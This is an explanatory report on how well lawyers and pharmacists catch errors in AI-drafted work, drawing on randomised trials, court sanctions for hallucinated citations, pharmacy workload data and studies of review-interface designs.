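A strong model may well notice it too. Nanonets' *Claude for Legal Teams*, a vendor's guide, describes Claude reading the entire contract before flagging anything because clauses interact. Its example is an unlimited indemnity that looks alarming until a limit on liability three sections later partly offsets it. The definition of Charges instead makes a safe-looking clause dangerous. But the lawyer cannot tell from the edit whether the model checked the definition, because it could change 100% to 150% and cite the same rule either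 way.

Comparing versions would reveal the definition only if the supplier had changed it between rounds. If it was in the supplier's first draft, there is no earlier text to compare it with, except perhaps the manufacturer's standard form.

It is safer to leave the definition of Charges alone and rewrite the cap as 150% of all sums payable under the agreement in that year, which brings the limit to £600,000. Before widening the definition instead, the lawyer would have to find every other clause that uses the word. For example, if another clause lets the supplier raise the Charges by 5% a year, adding the subscription to the definition could increase the manufacturer's first-year cost under that clause from at most £600 to £20,000.

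The playbook also needs correcting, because its rule relied on a word that the other side could define. If the rule required a cap of at least 150% of everything the manufacturer pays in a year, the model and the next lawyer could check the cap against a figure.

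## How often lawyers catch errors in AI work

Evidence on how well lawyers catch AI errors comes mainly from randomised trials in which law students did legal work with and without AI, and from many published court decisions about lawyers who filed AI errors. Researchers graded the finished work in the trials, so the results do not separate the errors that students caught from those the AI never made. The court decisions cover only errors that the lawyers failed to catch. A legal department therefore cannot use either source to estimate how likely its lawyers are to notice that "Charges" covers only the support fee.

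### Trials with law students

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, co-wrote all three trials described here. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They timed the students and graded the work blind. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

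The second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer kinds of tool. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that searches legal sources and passes what it finds to a language model. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from two universities each did six tasks: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, or about 42 per task.

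Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. o1-preview made the students' analysis deeper. Vincent did not add fabrications to their work, a result Schwarcz and colleagues credit to Vincent alone. They suggest that a tool combining retrieval with a reasoning model might do better than either. Two law firms helped fund the trial, and the makers of both tools provided free access but no money. Both tools date from 2024, so current ones would probably produce better drafts.

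The result for Vincent is good news for anyone who uses the finished work, but it shows little about how well the students checked the tool's output. Two fabrications could remain in 100 drafts because the tool produced 20 and the students caught 90% of them, or because it produced only two and nobody checked anything. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the tool's raw output with what each student handed in.

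The AI output the students used probably did contain some errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems of this type hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those systems were about the same age as Vincent, and the rates are for answers that no lawyer had yet reviewed.

The third trial tested whether AI help weakens users' grasp of the law. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved the overall performance of about 100 law students by nearly 60%. Students who had AI in the early stages understood the legal principles just as well later. That is more encouraging than the finding that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours after three months with AI support. But understanding a principle is different from noticing that a draft misstates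 it, and these students had not spent months approving AI drafts.

None of the three trials had people review an AI mark-up with known errors. The contract task in the second trial was drafting, which doesn't require looking for problems in another party's wording. A direct test would give practising lawyers the supply contract from earlier, with the AI's needless edit, invented court decision and overlooked price term, and count how many of these three errors they found. A second group would review the same contract without the AI's edits, as a baseline.

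Biro and colleagues ran a similar test with doctors, who caught only 25% to 35% of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Lawyers might do better because close reading is much of what clients pay them for, or worse because a contract is far longer than a message and the error may be in a schedule at the back.

### How an error gets into the Charlotin database

The largest collection of lawyers' failures to catch AI errors is a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin started it in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where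 court information is easier to obtain.

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

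An error is therefore recorded only if it gets past the lawyer, someone else notices it, it appears in a written decision and Charlotin learns of it. There may be nothing to record if an opponent points out a false citation and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, or if nobody notices that the citation is false.

Many of the 2,334 cases did not involve a lawyer. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Lawyers make up a smaller share of a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, in which Lee (2026) attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or law-firm teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the figures do not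 show which group makes more errors.

The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the October count. But Robert reports that quarterly totals for all users have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 reported for the whole quarter to date, so at least some of the additions were probably older decisions. The recent totals may also rise as more older decisions are found. Even a real fall would not show that lawyers are checking better, since better models alone could cause it.

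Charlotin and Lee disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025. He writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have solved the problem by now. Both can be right about their own collections, because neither knows how many filings contained AI text.

Specialist legal tools appear in the database too. Lawyers or courts named the tool in only 117 of the US entries involving lawyers. By Vaquill's count, about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In one of these, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research assistant from the publisher of Westlaw. These counts can't be used to rank the tools, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one, but they are a reason to check an expensive legal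 product's output as carefully as a general chatbot's.

### A correction that kept the error

In November 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes, fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 over an AI-assisted brief. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, had described what happened in a July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), which required the lawyer and his firm to explain themselves.

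The lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing, which he attributed to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief.

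The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the brief cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, to support the claim that people who manage an organisation nearly always share its financial interests. Will found no such claim in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. When the other side pointed out that the descriptions were still wrong, Rollo replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

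*Perconti* is a real case, so a lawyer who only checks that it exists will miss the error. To find it, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence that cites it. As models invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors may be of this kind, which takes longer to check.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa's commentary on the November ruling, adds that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and condense arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. Rollo then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

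From July 2025, the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check all AI output for mistakes and gaps. Over 200 staff had taken the firm's course on AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) confirms that the fine was $2,500 and that the court did not penalise the firm. According to Brinsa, the court saw no point in ordering Rollo to take more training because he had already completed several courses and led the firm's own training.

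The errors in this brief probably got through because each person relied on someone else's reading and the policy had no step to hold the brief until an experienced lawyer had opened the cases. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, since the brief had a named reviewer who knew a good deal about AI, two people assigned to check the citations, and a written rule that covered the situation.

In her July order, Will asked whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the final version. The question is useful for any team with several reviewers, because one of them can catch an error and the team can still send out the wrong file.

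The failed correction is in some ways more worrying than the original mistake, because by then Rollo knew there was a problem. Other lawyers have made similar failed corrections. Vaquill describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that depended on them. According to Charlotin, the lawyers in the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, answered a challenge to six non-existent decisions by submitting copies that ChatGPT had also written.

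An error should not count as caught if the reviewer responds to a warning by editing the nearest words without correcting the problem. For example, if a colleague complained that the software supplier's liability cap was too low, a lawyer could raise it from 150% to 200% of the Charges. This would lift the cap only from £18,000 to £24,000, even though the higher percentage would look generous.

### Signing what someone else has checked

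American courts often require out-of-state lawyers to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court, who may also sign the filings. Local counsel is nominally an independent reviewer but may first see the document just before the deadline.

That happened in a second Delaware case, in federal court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief, and that a magistrate judge found three lawyers in violation of professional conduct rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, local counsel, had signed the brief, which suggested that he had read it carefully. He said that he had received it at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

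In Pennsylvania, a newly hired lawyer used AI on a memorandum that a senior lawyer in New York was supervising. The senior lawyer did not read the cited cases. She asked local counsel to sign and file the memorandum, and he did. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) noted that she then fired the new lawyer and did not explain why she had missed the memorandum's errors herself.

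In a case against the retailer Overstock, one of the plaintiff's lawyers admitted to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas that he had used generative AI to research and draft a brief without checking the authorities it cited. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that his co-counsel signed the brief without reviewing it, and that local counsel signed without checking the citations. The court did not sanction an associate on the case, who had no supervisory authority.

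| Case | Who could have caught the errors before filing | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware Court of Chancery | The partner who signed, a junior lawyer and a paralegal | The other side |
| Delaware federal court | Three lawyers, including local counsel | The court |
| Pennsylvania federal court | A new lawyer, a senior lawyer and local counsel | The judge's staff |
| Kansas federal court | The lawyer who used AI, his co-counsel and local counsel | The other side |

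Adding a signature seems to have achieved very little in these cases. When any of three people could have checked a brief, each has some reason to think another did.

Judges' offices have had similar failures. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, published that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the office's usual review. Unlike the Kansas failure, these could not be fixed by retraining reviewers, because the drafts had skipped review.

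### Why the court cases give no catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors reviewers caught and how many they missed. Court decisions record only some of the missed errors. Suppose lawyers let 400 AI errors into court filings in a year. The database of court decisions would look the same whether they had removed another 400 before filing, for a catch rate of 50%, or another 39,600, for a catch rate of 99%.

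This limits what the Richards, Layton & Finger case can show about policies and training. It proves that a firm can have both and still file a false brief, but not that they are useless, because the other trained employees may have caught many errors that never became public. Finding out whether training helps would require comparing similar firms with and without it, or the same lawyers before and after it.

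There is some reason to think that lawyers catch a fair share of AI errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that they put 100,000 AI answers a year into drafts of US court filings and that one in ten contains an error. That would make 10,000 errors a year, compared with the 361 US entries involving lawyers in roughly the first nine months of 2026. For each of the other errors, either a lawyer removed it or it reached the court and nobody noticed it or wrote about it. The decisions don't show how many errors belong to each group.

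The database also consists mostly of commission errors, such as accepting an invented case or quotation, which a reader can expose by looking up the source. Omission errors are much harder to see. If the AI fails to find a decision that defeats the client's argument, and the lawyer does not look for one, every citation in the brief may still be accurate. The other side may win by citing the missing decision, but the judge would have no reason to mention AI. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how well lawyers catch omissions, which are the harder errors to find in contract review.

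### Errors in contracts surface late, if at all

Court filings get an unusually good second check. Citations are public, so anyone can look them up. The other side has money at stake and a right to reply, and the judge has staff who may read the cases too. In the Delaware Chancery case, the errors were found within five days.

Normally no judge reads a contract, and contracts rarely cite anything. The other side's lawyers read the mark-up, but they speak up to protect their own client. The supplier would object at once if the manufacturer's model had accidentally made the supplier's liability unlimited, but it has every reason to stay quiet if the model overlooks a definition that cuts that liability to £18,000. Negotiation therefore tends to remove the errors that help a lawyer's own client and leave the ones that hurt that client.

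How long an error stays hidden depends on what triggers the clause. The manufacturer would discover the supplier's right to raise prices on 14 days' notice at the first increase, perhaps within months. It would discover a missed renewal date when it tried to leave the contract. The liability cap matters only if the software fails and causes a loss above £18,000, and most contracts end without such a loss.

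Suppose a company has 50 contracts with a badly defined cap, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss large enough to expose the error. Over three years, the company should expect one or two of the 50 errors to surface, but it has a 22% chance of seeing none (0.99 to the power of 150). Its legal team could then report three years without a complaint, although all 50 contracts were defective and the reviewers caught none. The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure will vary with the kind of contract.

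Lawyers who review contracts also get little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas a litigator who files a false citation may hear about it within a week. By the time a bad definition in a contract costs anyone money, the reviewer may have changed jobs and the AI draft may no longer exist.

Even then, the error is unlikely to enter any public count, because companies often settle contract disputes privately or take them to confidential arbitration. Vaquill found that contract was the most common subject of the US database entries involving lawyers (135 of 587), but these are lawsuits about contracts in which a lawyer filed AI errors in court, rather than cases in which AI reviewed the contract badly. Errors in contract review are also harder to attribute to AI than non-existent court decisions, which point strongly to a language model, because a person could also have missed a one-sided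 definition of "Charges".

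## How much time a real check needs

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, the report of the pill trial, states that the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022 and that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying medications. Both figures are usable as rough guides, but their sources support slightly different claims.

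### Prescriptions per week and seconds per prescription

The weekly figure of 1,215 comes from the National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA), which represents independent pharmacies, so it leaves out the chains. It matches the NCPA's figure for 2021. For 2022, NCPA (2023) gave 66,218 prescriptions per store, or 1,273 a week, but the following year's edition put the 2022 total at only 59,758, according to Chain Drug Review's *NCPA releases 2024 digest report*.

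Newer figures are higher. NCPA (2025) reports a jump in 2024 and thinks pharmacy closures may have caused it. *Pharmacies as Pillars of Rural Health Outcomes* (Greenwalt, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) covers all US retail pharmacies, using data from IQVIA, which employs the authors.

| Year | Pharmacies counted | Prescriptions per pharmacy | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Independent | 63,228 | 1,216 |
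| 2022 | Independent | 66,218, later 59,758 | 1,273, later 1,149 |
| 2023 | Independent | 59,644 | 1,147 |
| 2024 | Independent | 67,601 | 1,300 |
| 2026 | All retail | about 78,000 | about 1,500 |

IQVIA published the last figure in July, so it is presumably part projection. More than 2,000 US pharmacies closed in 2025, and a single rural closure displaced as many as 35,000 prescriptions. If one neighbouring pharmacy filled all of them over the course of a year, it would have about 670 more to check each week.

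Prescription counts are a crude measure of work. Neighbourhood Pharmacies' *Pharmacy Performance Benchmarks July 2026* (2026) gives a Canadian average of 69,837 prescriptions per pharmacy a year, with averages of 164,325 in Quebec and 51,875 in the other provinces. The drug cost per prescription in Quebec is about half what it is elsewhere, which suggests that pharmacies there dispense smaller quantities more often.

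The lower end of the 30% to 48% range seems to come from *Pharmacist's time spent* (Karia, Norman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers shadowed 24 pharmacists in 15 Australian pharmacies for 274 hours. Dispensing took 30% to 33% of the pharmacists' time, but that category covered all handling of drugs and prescriptions, including filling blister packs, so verification alone took less. The upper end presumably comes from the other paper cited for the range, Hohmeier and colleagues' 2020 assessment of pharmacists' preferences about delegating work.

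*What does a pharmacist do?* (Negaard, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) is a better source for verification. It recorded pharmacists' activities every five minutes and found that verifying prescriptions took 31% of their time, though only one of the five settings was retail. For the clinical part of the check, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Dear pharmacist, what do you do all day?* describes a study of 10 London pharmacies in which pharmacists spent 10.6% of their time checking whether prescriptions were clinically appropriate.

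Suppose a pharmacy handles 1,500 prescriptions a week, and assume one pharmacist is on duty for 60 hours. That allows 2.4 minutes per prescription for everything the pharmacist does, including phone calls and vaccinations. If verification takes 31% of the pharmacist's time, it gets 45 seconds per prescription. If the clinical check takes 10.6%, it gets 15 seconds. For a patient who already takes ten drugs, the pharmacist would have 1.5 seconds to check the new drug against each one.

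Those figures combine studies from different countries, and a routine refill needs less time than a new drug, but the gap is large. In the Chinese outpatient study, junior pharmacists took about 65 seconds per drug without the model and 31 with it, based on Liu and colleagues' times divided by the average of 2.16 drugs per prescription. At the faster pace, 1,500 single-drug prescriptions a week would take 13 hours, while the 10.6% share allows a little over six.

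A pharmacy can find some of the missing time by moving pharmacists' other work to technicians. NACDS, the chain pharmacies' trade association, reports on a pilot in which technicians took over the final check of the filled product. The share of pharmacists' time spent on dispensing fell from 67% to 49%. NACDS has an interest in cheaper dispensing, but it also reports fewer undetected errors with technicians checking in a Tennessee pilot with 14 pharmacies.

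### The time it takes to read a contract

Contract work has no standard unit like the prescription in pharmacy, and many of the published timings come from companies that sell review software. One such company, LawGeex, reported in 2018 that 20 lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to review five nondisclosure agreements, or about 18 minutes per agreement.

Reading speed gives a lower limit on review time that doesn't depend on a vendor's figures. At 400 words a page and 200 words a minute, a four-page NDA takes eight minutes to read and a thirty-page supply contract takes an hour, not counting time to look up definitions or consult the playbook. Anthropic's report that its lawyers went from hours to minutes per agreement is compatible with a full reading of the NDA but would be hard to reconcile with a full reading of the supply contract.

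### Long sessions and rare errors

People get worse at watching for something the longer they watch. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They began missing more jumps within the first half-hour. Lester and colleagues suggest that fatigue, mental overload and monotony might make a pharmacist's attention fade in the same way. Their trial can't show whether this happened, because every pharmacist saw the images within each block in the same order, and the later images may have been harder or easier.

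The finding probably applies best to a mail-order pharmacy, where someone may check bottles for hours, or to a lawyer with a stack of similar contracts. A pharmacist behind a shop counter rarely works for long without interruption. Karia and colleagues found that the median task lasted 1 minute 22 seconds and that interruptions were frequent. Most of the pharmacies in their study had no second pharmacist on site. At a shop counter, the more likely danger is losing track halfway through a list, although interruptions did not significantly affect automation bias in the medical students' prescribing experiment.

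People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search simulated baggage X-rays for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target learn to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

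Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. When the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30%.

Rarity is therefore a second reason, besides automation bias, why a better model's remaining errors can be harder to catch. Wolfe's figures give an idea of how large this effect could be. If a model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 outputs and reviewers miss 16% of the errors, 16 errors get through. If a better model is wrong in 1% and reviewers miss 30%, three get through. The better model is still much safer, but a tenfold drop in errors produces only about a fivefold drop in the errors reviewers miss.

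Checking a contract or a drug list involves more reasoning than spotting a tool in a bag, so the figures for those checks could be quite different. A proper test would give reviewers the same wrong drafts and vary only the number of correct ones mixed in. None of the three main pharmacist studies did this, and the pill trial made errors common by design.

### How many flags are true

A flag is also less likely to be right when problem prescriptions are rarer. Liu and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 100% in their sample and a specificity of about 90%, meaning that it correctly passed about 90% of appropriate prescriptions. The share of its flags that are right can still be well below 90% if few prescriptions have a problem.

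Take 1,000 prescriptions of which 5% have a problem.

1. Fifty prescriptions have a problem, and the model flags all 50.
2. The other 950 have none, but the model wrongly flags 10% of them, which is 95.
3. The pharmacist therefore sees 145 flags, of which 50 are true.
4. The share of true flags is 50 ÷ 145, or about 35%.

The general formula is:

share of true flags = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

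| Prescriptions with a problem | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (the study's sample) | 290 | 71 | 80% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 35% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but the number of true flags falls while the number of false ones hardly changes. If each flag takes two minutes to check (an assumed figure), the pharmacist spends about two and a half minutes per real problem in the first row and nearly six in the last. The two pharmacists in the study accepted 86% of the flags, which worked well when 80% were true. Accepting flags at the same rate in a pharmacy with a 5% problem rate would lead to many unnecessary calls to doctors.

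A buyer who sees a vendor's figure for "alert accuracy" should therefore ask how common problems were in the test. This may differ by kind of problem, and the 80% figure doesn't cover significant interactions because the sample had none.

Problems are hardest to catch among the unflagged prescriptions because they are so rare there. The study's results are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 94%. At a 5% problem rate, that would leave about three missed problems among 858 unflagged prescriptions, or one in 286. In the pill trial, two of the classifier's 62 approvals were wrong, or one in 31, and pharmacists still accepted some of those. Someone reading unflagged prescriptions at work may go days without finding a problem, and will struggle to keep reading them properly.

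### When an AI draft saves time

AI drafting saves time only if:

review time + (share of drafts that need correcting × correction time) < time for the same work unaided

The result depends heavily on what "review time" includes. The table compares a check in which the reviewer reads only the AI draft with one in which they also look for problems independently. All the figures are assumed except the pharmacy's 9.5% correction rate, which is the rate of false flags from the 5% example. The table excludes time spent acting on a real problem, such as calling the doctor, because it arises either way.

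| | New prescription, patient on several drugs | Thirty-page supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 120 seconds | 180 minutes |
| Reviewer's own look for problems | 60 seconds | 90 minutes |
| Checking the AI draft | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Corrections | 9.5% × 240 = 23 seconds | 40% × 45 = 18 minutes |
| Total with a real check | 113 seconds | 128 minutes |
| Total if the reviewer reads only the draft | 53 seconds | 38 minutes |

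With a real check, the pharmacist saves seven seconds per prescription. Across 1,500 such prescriptions a week, that would be almost three hours, but the saving disappears if more than 12.5% of drafts need correcting. The lawyer saves 52 minutes and would still save 25 minutes if every draft needed correcting.

The lawyer can save more time than the pharmacist because much of the unaided work is writing, which the model can do while the lawyer still reads everything. A pharmacist checking for interactions writes very little and spends most of the time looking, so a large time saving has to come from looking faster or looking less. Reviewing an NDA is closer to the pharmacist's work. If unaided review takes 18 minutes and a full reading takes eight, little time is left to save once the lawyer has also checked the playbook and the edits.

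Reviewers in both professions save far more time by reading only the draft. A manager who compares average review times before and after the software arrives would prefer that result. The comparison leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers miss, which for one bad liability cap could exceed years of saved legal fees.

### Efficient review or skipped checking

Faster review is the reason for buying the software, so a short review time is not by itself evidence of a bad check. If a pharmacist used to spend a minute finding the right page of a reference and the model now displays the passage, losing that minute does no harm. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the time saving to this, and their pharmacists became more accurate as they got faster.

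In the same study, the model linked each alert to its evidence in the package insert, which explains why flagged prescriptions went faster. But the pharmacists working with the model also finished every one of the 136 unflagged prescriptions sooner, even though these had no alerts, and that should make a manager cautious. Perhaps they reasonably relied on the model for part of the check, which led to no errors because there were no misses in the sample.

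The most direct evidence would come from deliberately leaving known problems out of AI drafts. If reviewers using those drafts find as many of the omitted problems as unaided reviewers do, in less time, the gain is real. If they find fewer, they saved some of that time by checking less.

Ordinary timing records can also help, provided the pharmacy or legal department doesn't reduce them to one average. A patient on ten drugs should take longer to review than a patient on two, and a thirty-page contract longer than an NDA. If approval takes about eight seconds however many drugs are listed, the reviewer is probably not checking the whole list. A lawyer who approves 12,000 words in six minutes is probably not checking the whole contract either. Comparing busy hours with quiet ones is also useful. Software that makes the work quicker should do so at any hour, so review times that shrink only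 when there is a queue suggest that reviewers are cutting the check short.

Managers may have little reason to look into this. Mostafavi (2026) recalls in *Beyond Prescription Volume* that the number of prescriptions sold could determine the manager's bonus at the chain pharmacy he used to manage. An extra minute of checking lowers that number immediately, while a missed interaction may never appear in the pharmacy's figures. Higher volume can also use up any time the software saves. A pharmacist who needs half as long per prescription but gets twice as many has no more time for a ten-drug list than before.

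## Screen and procedure choices that change what reviewers catch

Extra time improves a check only if reviewers spend it looking for errors, and the screen and procedure affect whether they do. Researchers have tested several screen and procedure designs, but few of the tests involved pharmacists, and those with legal questions used laypeople.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think the case through. Medicine had such steps long before AI, including checklists and pauses before confirming a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was correct on 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise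 that ingredient, so participants had to spot it themselves. A pharmacist looking for an unlisted interaction has a similar but much harder problem.

In some rounds, the AI's suggestion and reasons appeared immediately. In others, participants had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

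| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Any of the three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but the rate stayed far below what people managed with no AI. The overall score barely changed, because participants also followed less of the good advice. Judging from the averages, their success on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second delay. People also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between them.

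Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the best test on doctors, a trial with 70 US physicians. Some saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own, and others gave their own first. The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding first took 92 seconds longer per case among doctors who followed the instructions.

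This counts against deciding first as a way to raise average scores, but is weak evidence about catching errors. The AI alone scored 87% and doctors using conventional resources scored 75%, so a procedure that made doctors rely less on the AI could lower the average even if they caught more of its mistakes. The trial did not report cases with wrong AI advice separately. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, every physician decided first but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model contradicted them.

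People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether or not the AI was right. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

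Reviewers who decide before seeing the draft can notice what it omits, as in the simvastatin case, regardless of the effect on average scores. The benefit probably depends on writing their findings down, since a vague first impression is easy to revise.

### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence display should direct the reviewer's time to the drafts most likely to be wrong. In one version of the meal experiment, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but participants did no better than when they saw only the suggestion and reasons. Lester and colleagues' histogram may have helped pharmacists check pills, but their trial included too few wrong approvals to tell.

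Such a display can also make people careless about everything it marks as certain. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 70% of 50 wrong drafts, so 15 escape. With the display, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors marked uncertain but only 30% of the others. If the display marks 40 of the 50, 11 escape. If it marks 25, 20 escape, more than without the display. At these invented rates, the display has to mark two-thirds of the model's errors for the reviewer to catch as many as before. A buyer can ask a vendor what share of errors its display marks.

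In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend interfaces that show uncertainty and support verification. Their meta-analysis found factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, although they call the evidence preliminary. But a confidence score beside each warning cannot help reviewers notice warnings the model left out.

### Linking statements to their sources

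Links to sources should help by making claims easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits when deciding whether to rely on it. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. A link to the sentence in the simvastatin label that sets the 20 mg limit meets that condition, but a link to the whole label probably doesn't.

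An answer is more likely to be right when its sources seem to support it, but it can still be wrong. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the citations for each of 192 questions. The model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. That works out to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a citation that most of the physicians considered supportive. A reviewer who approved every answer with a convincing source would have let through nearly half of the errors.

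Citations also helped physicians accept good advice. When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to its answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. Removing citations could therefore do harm. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

Another idea is to show only part of an explanation, so that the reader has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on finding the shortest path through a network (264 participants) and correcting spelling and grammar (210 participants). Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

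The wording of the AI's output may also matter. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. A biased algorithm's recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This is some reason to display "raised potassium, takes lisinopril" instead of "do not dispense", although the study didn't test how many errors reviewers catch.

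The software cannot link to a source for a problem it leaves out. In contract review, it could list every term the playbook requires beside a link to the matching clause, so that a missing clause would show as a term with no link. The lawyer would still have to open the links, because the model may have matched a term to the wrong clause.

### Research after seeing the answer

Reviewers can also do their own research after reading the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research into how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. In both experiments, participants gave their own answer first and knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

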